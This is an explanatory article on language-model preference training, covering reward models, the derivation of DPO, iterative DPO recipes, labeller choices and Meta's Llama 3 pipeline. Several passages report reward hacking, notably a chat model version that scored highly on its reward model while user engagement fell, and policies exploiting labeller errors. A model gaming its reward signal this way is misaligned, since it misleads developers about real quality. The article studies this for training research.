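# Iterative preference refresh in language-model alignment, and whether iterative DPO can replace an explicit reward model

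## Preference training, reward models and DPO

Preference training is a stage of language-model development in which developers collect comparisons, each a judgement that one answer to a prompt is better than another, and adjust the model to make the better kind of answer more likely. For some years the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a second network, the reward model, to score answers, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. This method, known as DPO, takes less compute than RLHF and is much simpler to run.

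Original DPO trains once, on comparisons collected beforehand, and uses no separate reward model. Iterative DPO runs in rounds. In each round, the current model writes new answers, a person or an automated judge compares them, and training continues on the new comparisons. A reward model serves several purposes in earlier RLHF, and DPO removes the need for one of them. Whether fresh comparisons can replace what the reward model contributed depends largely on who or what judges the answers.

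### From example answers to preference pairs

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to answer them. Developers gather prompts with good answers and train the model to raise the probability of each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in these examples. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second family of open models, the company stopped collecting these examples after 27,540. Its researchers had found that answers sampled from the fine-tuned model were often as good as the ones annotators wrote by hand, so they moved the annotators from writing answers to comparing them.

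The result of a comparison is a preference pair: two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. To learn from such pairs one needs some assumption about how judgements relate to quality, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

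$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, a lead of three gives 95%. Chess ratings work on the same principle. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, a fact on which the derivation of DPO turns.

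The model cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also implies that errors vanish when one answer is far better, although tired people still make mistakes in such cases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed the second problem by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random.

### The explicit reward model and reinforcement learning

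An explicit reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers usually take a copy of the fine-tuned language model, replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, and train it on preference pairs to minimize

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\phi$ stands for the network's weights. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score pulls ahead. Once trained, the network can score answers that no person has read, in any quantity, and this is what makes it worth the trouble. It is a fallible judge all the same. The helpfulness model in *Llama 2* agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the helpfulness pairs where they called one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% where they saw little or no difference.

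The language model in training is called the policy, and is best thought of as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over answers to a prompt. Reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty for diverging from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy that is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's answers, and β sets how heavily it is weighted. Without the penalty, the policy would move toward answers unlike any the reward model was trained on, where a high score is weak evidence of a good answer. It would also tend to produce only a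 few high-scoring answers.

The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO). At each step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used SFT, a reward model and PPO, in that order, to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. PPO's drawbacks are that it has to generate text throughout training, keeps several large networks in memory, and is notoriously sensitive to hyperparameters.

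### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. Fix a prompt $x$ and any reward function $r$. Writing out the KL term, dividing by β and flipping the sign turns the maximization into the problem of minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right].$$

Now define a new distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

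Dividing by the partition function $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimize is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy does not affect $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by $Z(x)$.

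As a recipe this is useless, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{500}$ answers of a hundred tokens. But the formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels, and the intractable sum disappears:

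$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

It remains to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and to choose its weights so that the recorded preferences become as probable as possible. That is the DPO loss, averaged over the preference pairs:

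$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ goes by the name of implicit reward. This is the reward model's loss again, with the implicit reward in place of the network's score. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, warns against the common misreading that DPO involves no reward model at all. It fits one, and the policy is that model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution costs nothing in generality: so long as the reference model gives every answer some probability, any reward function can take this form, up to a constant for each prompt that affects neither the preferences nor the best policy.

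The DPO experiments, on models of up to six billion parameters, supported the theory. DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time with GPT-4 as judge, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. However, the theory shows only that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, so it guarantees nothing about the policy that DPO learns from a limited set of preference pairs.

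### A worked example

Suppose we have one preference pair for a prompt that asks why the sky is blue. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so it is a fairly large negative number. The figures below are invented and use β = 0.1.

| Answer | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy | Difference | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
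| Chosen | −42.0 | −40.0 | +2.0 | +0.20 |
| Rejected | −38.0 | −41.0 | −3.0 | −0.30 |

The implicit rewards differ by 0.50, so the policy's implied probability for the recorded preference is now σ(0.50) = 0.622, and the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474. At the start of training, the policy and reference model were identical, so both rewards were zero, the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.693.

The reference model gave the rejected answer about 55 times the probability of the chosen one ($e^4$), while the policy gives the chosen answer 2.7 times the probability of the rejected one. This large shift in the odds yields only 62% because β is 0.1, which makes the resulting difference in reward small.

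The gradient of the loss weights each pair by $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, so the updates shrink as the reward margin in favor of the preferred response grows. In this example, the weight was 0.5 at the outset and is 0.378 now. At a margin of 4 it would be 0.018, and the pair would barely change the policy any further.

A weakness of DPO is that it can reach the same loss while making the chosen answer less likely than it was at the start. If the policy's log-probabilities are −44 for the chosen answer and −45 for the rejected one, the implicit rewards are −0.20 and −0.70, and the margin is still 0.50. Lambert describes this as a typical outcome of DPO, in which both probabilities fall but the rejected answer's falls further. The lost probability must go to answers outside the pair, and the pair gives no information about whether those are any good.

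### Four jobs for a reward model

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits DPO with "eliminating the need for explicit reward modeling". That is true of training on pairs that already exist. But developers use reward models for at least four purposes:

- labelling new answers, that is, deciding which of two or more is better and so producing preference pairs;
- supplying the signal for reinforcement learning, where the score itself enters the update of the policy;
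- selecting data for fine-tuning, most often by rejection sampling, which draws several answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score;
- choosing checkpoints, the saved versions of a model among which developers must pick one to release or to build on.

A single system can use all of them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over fifteen model versions. A reward model picks the best of several answers to prompts from real users, and the developers fine-tune on the picks that score above a threshold. The reward model's scores also guide the reinforcement learning. In earlier versions, that stage used the DPO loss on newly sampled answers, so the scores in effect determined the preference labels. Before a release, the developers count how often reward models favour the new version's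 answers over the old one's.

That last use went wrong once. Version 12 won 70.7% of such comparisons on user traffic, well above the usual range, but in a live test with users, breadth of engagement barely rose and depth of engagement fell 2.9%. The policy had learned to score well on the reward model without a matching improvement for users. Nie and colleagues now treat any win rate above 65% as a warning. A reward model is a poor judge of a policy it helped train, and a developer who drops reinforcement learning but still chooses checkpoints by reward score can also end up favoring policies that exploit the reward model's errors.

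DPO removes only one use of a reward model, which is supplying the signal for reinforcement learning, because its loss has no place for an outside score. A reward model can still select answers in rejection sampling to prepare the model on which DPO starts, and it can still choose among the checkpoints DPO produces. It can also label preference pairs. Offline DPO needs no new labels because it uses a fixed set of pairs that someone has already labelled. Once the policy generates new answers, they need a labeller, which could be a person, a reward model, another language model following instructions, a program that checks answers, or perhaps the policy's own implicit reward. In the original DPO paper's experiment on film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues used a ready-made sentiment classifier that effectively served as an explicit reward model. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000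 openings and used the classifier to form six preference pairs per opening.

### Why fixed pairs go stale

Labelling new answers is a nuisance, but one reason to do it is that old pairs become less useful as the policy trains, as the worked example shows. In *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) tracked 4,134 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical solutions while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a loss closely related to DPO's. At three points in training, they ranked the pairs by how useful an update each offered. The rank correlation between the early and late lists was below 0.5. Some pairs that had been instructive were by then saturated, meaning that the policy already ordered them correctly and they produced almost no gradient. Wu and colleagues respond by choosing better among the old pairs, which helps but cannot add comparisons missing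 from the data.

The more serious problem is that the policy changes during training. Eventually the preference pairs contain answers it would no longer give and none of the mistakes it now makes. PPO has some protection because it computes the KL penalty on the policy's current answers, and so penalises drift wherever it occurs. DPO's loss uses only the answers in the dataset. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that offline DPO therefore needs data covering essentially everything the reference model might generate, and that without this coverage it can end up favouring answers outside the data.

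*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the benefit of refreshing preference data. It compares an offline learner, whose pairs all come from the starting policy, with an on-policy learner, which samples and labels new pairs from each updated policy. Let $C$ measure how poorly the starting policy covers the answers that matter, and let $\varepsilon$ be the tolerated error. In the worst case, the offline learner needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, while the on-policy learner needs on the order of $C \log(1/\varepsilon)$. For an error of 0.01, the multipliers of $C$ are 10,000 and 4.6, ignoring constants. The on-policy learner needs fewer comparisons because each round brings the policy nearer its target, which makes the next batch of answers more informative. The theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences,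 a simple linear form of policy, and a labeller that reports the true preference probabilities without bias. The last assumption is the one in doubt when a developer proposes to do without a reward model.

Fresher preference data is not always better in practice. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports cases where pairs from the current policy did not help and answers from a more distant source did. It argues that the quality and diversity of the answers also matter, not only the mismatch between data and policy. That seems right, and it is compatible with the theory. For example, two nearly identical answers from the current policy are fully on-policy but give the model little to learn from.

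Reward models also become less accurate on newer data. Nie and colleagues tested one trained on comparisons up to September 2024. It ordered 72.5% of that month's pairs correctly, but only 57.2% of October's, where guessing would give 50%. A later model whose training data included the October batch scored 72.1% on it. Some of the drop presumably reflects changes in what users were asking, not only changes in the model that was answering. A developer who refreshes the answers but keeps an old reward model to label them should expect the labels to get worse over time.

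### Refreshed feedback before DPO

Refreshing preference data during training predates DPO. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from human comparisons of short video clips. The agent acted while people compared clips of its recent behavior and a reward model learned from the comparisons so far. Results were poor when all the comparisons were gathered at the beginning instead. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the approach to text, with the option of collecting new samples and periodically retraining the reward model.

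In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic ran the cleanest early test of preference refresh on a large language model. They had crowdworkers compare answers from the best policy so far, added the results to the existing data, and retrained both the reward model and the policy. To check that the gain did not come from more data or better settings, they trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings on equal amounts of data. The first used about 44,000 comparisons from the original collection. The second used roughly 15,000 of those, 15,000 comparisons of answers picked by rejection sampling, and 15,000 of answers from refreshed policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) adds that more frequent updates bring a larger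 benefit but require training more models.

Meta followed the same pattern for *Llama 2*, collecting human comparisons in weekly batches. It explained that a reward model's accuracy falls quickly when the policy's answers change, so each new round of tuning needed comparisons on the latest model's output. These projects all used reinforcement learning, and the new human judgements affected the policy only through the reward model's scores. Refreshing the preference data began as a way to keep the reward model accurate. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) still described the iterative form of DPO as largely unexplored.

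## How a refresh round works

Two papers from December 2023 describe running DPO in rounds. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 10,000 human preference pairs. They then had it answer 20,000 further prompts, labelled the answers with a reward model, and trained again on the old and new pairs together. They called this iterative DPO. An automated judge preferred the first model's answers to those of OpenAI's Davinci-003 in 50.2% of cases, and the second model's in 53.6%. The second model had learned from three times as many prompts, so the gain cannot all be attributed to fresh sampling. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, derived nearly the same procedure from theory by asking how a learner should collect comparisons when no fixed dataset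 covers the answers it may later give.

The developer starts from a policy $\pi_0$, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, and a collection of preference pairs, which may be empty. Each round turns the current policy $\pi_t$ into $\pi_{t+1}$. The developer:

1. draws a batch of prompts;
2. samples K answers to each prompt from $\pi_t$;
3. passes the answers to a labeller, which scores or compares them;
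4. forms preference pairs from the labels;
5. trains the policy on the pairs with the DPO loss, which gives $\pi_{t+1}$;
6. keeps the old reference model or replaces it with $\pi_{t+1}$.

After the last round, the developer tests the saved policies on held-out prompts and keeps the best one. *RLHF Workflow* documents the full procedure for a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters. The recipe dates from 2024 and its models are outdated, but papers from 2025 and 2026 still use variations of the same six steps.

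### Choosing the prompts

Prompts are the easiest part to obtain, since most labellers don't need a reference answer for each one. *RLHF Workflow* gathered 60,000 from public collections and used a new batch of 20,000 in each of three rounds. Reusing prompts also works, because the policy answers them differently after it has changed. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used the same 8,000 mathematics questions for six rounds of training.

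Many prompts teach the policy nothing, because it already handles them well. The difficulty is to find these before paying for answers to them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, published a method for this in 2026. They rate a preference pair by

$$\log \pi_t(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_t(y_w \mid x),$$

which is high when the policy finds the rejected answer $y_l$ more probable than the chosen answer $y_w$. The rating costs nothing extra, since sampling has already produced both probabilities, but it does require the answers. They therefore generate pairs for a random 3% of the prompts and use them to train an embedding model, which places prompts close together if they tend to lead to similar pairs. Next they cluster all the prompts and treat the clusters as slot machines with unknown payouts. The method repeatedly draws prompts from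 the cluster with the best total of average rating and a bonus for having been tried seldom, and it stops once it has answers for 30% of the pool.

The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B with online DPO. One EFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and the scores are averages over two groups of benchmarks.

| Training data in each round | Compute (EFLOPs) | Tasks with fixed answers | Open-ended tasks |
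|---|---|---|---|
| Random 30% of prompts | 5.82 | 39.25 | 57.21 |
| 30% of pairs with the widest reward margins | 11.29 | 41.56 | 59.97 |
| 30% of prompts, by cluster | 5.97 | 42.79 | 61.88 |
| All prompts | 19.80 | 42.43 | 61.95 |

The saving is about threefold, with no visible loss. Choosing pairs by reward margin does worse and takes more work, since the developer must first generate and score everything. The theory behind the rating is weaker than the results. A higher rating need not mean a larger gradient, because a function's slope need not grow with its value, though Zhang and colleagues present the link as mathematically certain. The rating also favours pairs whose chosen answer is the longer one, because longer texts have lower log-probabilities.

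### Sampling the answers

A preference pair needs at least two answers, and sampling more gives the labeller a wider choice. If the scores of a policy's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the best and worst of K answers is 1.1 standard deviations for K = 2, 2.1 for K = 4, 2.8 for K = 8 and 3.5 for K = 16. Each doubling of K doubles the work of generating and scoring answers but widens the gap by less than the previous doubling did. Xu and colleagues used four answers.

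The other control is temperature, which divides the model's raw token scores before they become probabilities. A value below 1 concentrates the samples on likely answers, and a value above 1 spreads them out. The algorithm in *RLHF Workflow* draws half the answers at a temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7. Xiong and colleagues prove their guarantee for a learner that draws one answer from the best current policy and the other from a second policy, which differs from the first as informatively as possible without straying far from it. No formula measures how informative a difference is for a neural network, so as a practical substitute developers vary the temperature, sample from checkpoints saved at different times, or take the best of several answers. Best-of-n sampling stays close to the policy, with a KL divergence from ordinary sampling of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.2 for eight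 answers.

A calculation in the same paper shows why several modest rounds work better than one huge one. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the probability of an answer by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, for each additional point of reward. Suppose that the starting model's typical answer falls one point short of the best. A developer who tried to imitate the ideal policy in one step, by sampling from the starting model and keeping each answer with a probability proportional to that multiplier, would keep roughly one answer in 22,000. With eleven intermediate policies, each built by sampling from the one before, the developer would keep about 40% of answers at each step.

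### Five kinds of labeller

| Labeller | Cost before the first label | Cost of each label | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Recruiting and instructing annotators | Paid time for every comparison | Too slow to judge every sampled answer |
| Explicit reward model | A set of preference pairs and a training run | One pass through the network per answer | Loses accuracy as the policy changes |
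| Prompted language model | Writing the instructions | One query per answer or comparison | Only as good as the model's judgement |
| Answer checker | A reference answer or test for every prompt | Almost nothing | Works only where answers are checkable |
| Policy's implicit reward | None beyond DPO itself | One pass through the reference model per answer | Adds no outside information |

Of the labellers in the table, only people supply new evidence of what people want. Meta used human labellers for Llama 3, which the next section covers. They were too expensive for *RLHF Workflow*, which trained a reward model on a broad mixture of public preference datasets and used the model's scores in place of human judgements.

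The team also built a pairwise preference model, which takes two answers and predicts the winner. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test made of answer pairs with known winners, it was right 94.7% of the time, against 86.4% for the reward model. The team still labelled with the reward model, largely because scoring sixteen answers takes sixteen passes, while comparing every pair takes 120. A scalar score also made it easy to subtract a penalty for length.

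A prompted language model needs no training, but may judge badly. When asked which answer was better, the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B chose correctly on 44.3% of RewardBench's hard chat pairs, below the 50% expected from chance. The same model reached 65.1% after it was trained as a reward model. A current frontier model would do far better than the untrained 8B model, but at a higher price per query.

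Labellers can also be combined, with an expensive one keeping a cheaper one up to date. Tu and colleagues did this with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution separately. In each of three rounds, DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, marked the current policy's solutions step by step, using only 7,500 queries, and the researchers retrained the reward model on the marks. The reward model's score at finding faulty steps rose from 73.6 to 80.0, and the average score of the policy trained on its labels rose from 62.7 after the first round to 65.8 after the third.

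### Forming pairs

Developers most often label the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and discard the rest. This suits a fallible reward model, which is most reliable when the answers clearly differ in quality, as Meta's figures for Llama 2 showed. Using every possible pair, as Rafailov and colleagues did for film reviews, needs no extra scoring but includes pairs that are close in quality, where the reward model is less reliable.

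For human labels, there is a good argument for the opposite advice. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) examines which two answers a person should compare if each comparison costs money. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to $\sigma(\Delta)\,\sigma(-\Delta)$, where Δ is the difference between the answers' rewards. This product is 0.25 for equally good answers, 0.20 at a difference of one point and 0.045 at three, so a comparison provides less information when its result is easier to predict. The information also depends on how differently the two answers would change the model's weights, so near-duplicates are useless. A good pair therefore has answers of similar quality but different content.

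PILAF, the resulting method, draws both answers from the current policy half of the time. In the other half, it draws them from two altered versions. With $h_\theta$ and $h_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the token scores of the policy and the reference model, these versions use

$$(1+\beta)\,h_\theta - \beta\, h_{\mathrm{ref}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad (1-\beta)\,h_\theta + \beta\, h_{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

The first moves slightly further in the direction training has already taken, and the second moves slightly back. Feng and colleagues prove that, with pairs from the exact version of this scheme, a DPO update points in nearly the same direction as an update on the true objective, the reward minus the KL penalty. Each altered answer requires both networks, so a pair takes three units of generation on average, compared with two for ordinary sampling. The labeller judges only one pair per prompt either way.

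The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B in a second round of iterative DPO, with every run starting from the same first-round model. PILAF scored highest on the objective, at −12.30, compared with −13.68 for ordinary sampling and −13.37 for a version of best against worst that used the policy's implicit reward to pick two of eight answers for labelling. PILAF matched the final reward of the other methods with around 40% less training, and so correspondingly fewer labels. However, the same reward model stood in for the human annotators and scored the results. It labelled close pairs as reliably as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, but tired or hurried people may not.

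It therefore makes sense to discard most labels and keep those most likely to be correct when labels are easy to produce but often wrong, as with a reward model. When labels are expensive and fairly reliable, closer pairs should be worth labeling.

### Old pairs and the reference model

The DPO step is the same as in offline training. In the *RLHF Workflow* recipe, it runs for two passes over the data with β = 0.1 and batches of 128 pairs. In the iterative version, the developer also has pairs from earlier rounds, a policy that has already trained on them, and a choice of reference models.

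Xu and colleagues pooled old and new pairs and restarted from the fine-tuned model each round. This keeps the original human judgements in the training data and later mistakes out of the starting weights, but it is slow. The algorithm in *RLHF Workflow* also pools the pairs, but in practice the team continued from the previous round's policy, which halved the training time with no loss of performance that they could see. The halving is consistent with the number of batches processed over three rounds. Restarting means training on one batch, then two, then three, for a total of six, while training on each batch only as it arrives means a total of three. Zhang and colleagues train only on the current round's pairs.

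A developer could also multiply the loss on old pairs by a factor that shrinks as the pairs age. None of these recipes does this. It is less necessary when the reference model is unchanged, because the DPO gradient already gives little weight to pairs that the policy orders correctly by a wide margin.

That protection disappears when the current policy becomes the new reference model, because every margin returns to zero and every pair gets a weight of 0.5 again, including pairs the policy learned long ago. It is therefore more natural to keep old pairs when the reference stays fixed and to discard them when it is reset.

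Resetting also changes what the loop is aiming at. Suppose, for simplicity, that the reward $r$ stays the same and that each round reaches its optimum. With $\pi_0$ as a fixed reference, the optimum is always the $\pi^*$ of the DPO derivation, and fresh data only improve the estimate of $r$. With a reset, each round multiplies the previous policy by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ again, so that after T rounds

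$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{T r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the reference is reset each round, three rounds at β = 0.1 amount to one round at β = 0.033, and the policy can keep drifting from its starting point as long as the rounds continue. Xiong and colleagues avoid this by keeping $\pi_0$ as the reference, because they want to maximize the reward with its KL penalty. They observe that resetting resembles methods that maximize the reward alone. Zhang and colleagues reset because they associate a static reference with stalled progress and with reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the labeller's errors. Their point about reward hacking is hard to reconcile with the algebra, because a weaker tie to the starting model leaves more room to exploit a flawed reward. Resetting makes most sense when the labels are trustworthy and the starting model is far from good enough.

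### The 2024 recipe in numbers

In one round of *RLHF Workflow*, the policy generates sixteen answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and a reward model scores all 320,000 answers. (Elsewhere the paper gives eight answers per prompt, which would halve the number of answers and scores.) The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt form a preference pair, which gives at most 20,000 pairs, or fewer if the team drops prompts whose two selected answers are identical. With sixteen answers per prompt, at least seven in eight answers are therefore not used in DPO training. Two passes over 20,000 pairs in batches of 128 amount to about 310 policy updates. Three rounds require up to 960,000 reward-model scores and no new human judgements.

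The team tested the resulting model on three chat benchmarks, all of which use a language model as judge. AlpacaEval 2 reports a length-controlled win rate, which is how often the judge prefers the model's answers to a baseline's, corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. MT-Bench scores conversations out of ten. Chat-Arena-Hard reports a win rate on difficult prompts without correcting for length.

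| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Chat-Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 10.2 | 7.69 | 5.6 |
| One-pass DPO | 22.5 | 8.17 | 22.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 8.46 | 29.1 |
| Iterative DPO, penalty for length | 38.1 | – | 22.1 |
| Iterative DPO, different reward model | 20.7 | – | 24.3 |

Iterative training beat a single pass on all three, and scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and code hardly changed. The main text does not specify which pairs the one-pass model trained on, so some of the gain may come from different data rather than from the refreshing.

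The last row of the table shows a run in which the team replaced its own reward model with UltraRM-13B, a public one with a stronger preference for long answers. The average answer length grew from 656 to 745, and the AlpacaEval 2 score fell below that of one-pass DPO. The policy had fresh answers in every round of that run too, so whether refreshing helped or hurt depended on which reward model labelled the answers. The length penalty cut the average length to 382 and moved two of the benchmarks in opposite directions.

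### Answer checkers in mathematics

An answer checker has no taste for length. It compares the final answer with a known solution, and any correct answer can form a pair with any incorrect one. The loop then needs no reward model, though it does need prompts on which the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that K attempts include both outcomes is

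$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K.$$

With eight attempts at a prompt, the chance of getting at least one correct and one incorrect answer is 99% at a success rate of $p = 0.5$ but 57% at $p = 0.9$, so the supply of pairs shrinks as the policy improves.

Tu and colleagues saw this kind of slowdown with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model already strong in mathematics. Performance had nearly levelled off after three rounds at a temperature of 0.7. To get more varied solutions, they raised the temperature to 1.0 for the next two rounds and 1.2 for the last, and performance improved further. Over the six rounds, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 32.0 to 48.2. Two reinforcement-learning projects that used the same base model and the same number of questions had reached 48.8 and 47.7. These differences mean little, because one of the benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only thirty problems, so one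 problem changes the average by 0.67 points.

The difference in compute is much larger. Tu and colleagues needed four A800 GPUs for less than a day, and spent about twice as long on sampling as on training. The project that scored 48.8 used 32 of the faster H100s for a day and a half.

They also compared the checker with reward models in single rounds on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. Training on random pairs of correct and incorrect solutions raised the model's average from 56.7 to 63.0. Pairing the highest-scored solution with the lowest-scored one gave 62.8 with a process reward model and 62.2 with a reward model that scored whole solutions. Combining the checker with the process reward model gave the best result, 64.0. The process reward model ranked the solutions, and incorrect ones that it had ranked too highly served as the rejected answers, which penalized the policy for errors that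 the reward model misses.

The same treatment barely changed the score of Llama-3.1-8B, which started at 25.4 and ended between 25.4 and 26.5, regardless of the labeller. The model had material for pairs, since at least one of its eight attempts was correct for 48% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test set. Tu and colleagues suggest that Llama, unlike Qwen, did not already check its work and backtrack, so the training could not reinforce that behaviour.

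## The Llama 3 recipe and what it kept

Meta ran a refresh loop on much larger models, with people as the labellers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how the company trained open models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Newer models have long since surpassed them, but few developers have described their post-training (everything that follows pretraining) in such detail. Meta trained a reward model and called it, along with the language model, the "backbone" of its post-training strategy. So although Llama 3 used DPO and no online reinforcement learning, it does not show that refreshed preference data can replace a reward model.

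### One round out of six

Meta went through six rounds. In each of them:

1. annotators compare answers written by the best models so far;
2. the team trains a reward model on all the comparisons collected to date;
3. the latest policy writes several answers to each of the annotators' prompts, typically between 10 and 30, and the reward model picks the best;
4. the team fine-tunes the pretrained model on these picks, on synthetic data aimed at particular skills, and on a small amount of human-curated data;
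5. DPO trains the fine-tuned model, mainly on the newest comparisons;
6. the best resulting models write answers for the next round.

Step 4 starts from the pretrained model, not the previous round's policy, so each round passes on data but not weights. Unlike Xu and colleagues, Meta also repeated the fine-tuning in every round, each time on answers from a stronger policy, and used the reward model to select which of those answers the next model would imitate.

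Llama 3's use of six rounds has no theoretical basis. In a 2024 post for the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert counts five rounds for Llama 2 and four for Nvidia's Nemotron 340B. He gives two practical reasons for working in rounds: annotation companies deliver their data in batches, and a series of small training runs shows early on whether a project is on track.

### The human comparisons

The annotators held conversations with the models, 3.8 turns long on average, and at each turn chose between two answers from two different models. Meta used several models at once, trained on different data and with different recipes, to get varied answers and models with different strengths. The annotators rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. They could then improve it by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to fix.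 Some prompts therefore have three ranked answers, with the edited one ranked first.

Meta trained only on pairs from the top two levels and discarded the rest, which it had also paid for. Feng and colleagues advise having people label close pairs, but Meta had reason to distrust such labels after its experience with near-ties in Llama 2.

Meta also changed the prompts from round to round, making them more complex as the models improved and aiming them at areas where the models still lagged. General English conversation, where no program can check the answers, accounted for 82% of the human comparisons. Code accounted for 7%, reasoning and tools for 6%, and other languages for 5%. The fine-tuning data had larger shares of reasoning and tools (21%) and code (15%).

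In a post on Interconnects, Lambert estimates from Llama 2 figures and rumours that Meta spent $10–20 million or more on preference data. Thomas Scialom, who led alignment work on Llama 3, thought the money was well spent and would have put the entire alignment-data budget into preference data.

### What the reward model contributed

Meta trained a copy of the pretrained language model as the reward model, using the comparisons and the usual Bradley–Terry loss. For Llama 2, it had added a margin to this loss to widen the score gap when annotators had a stronger preference. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk as the data grew.

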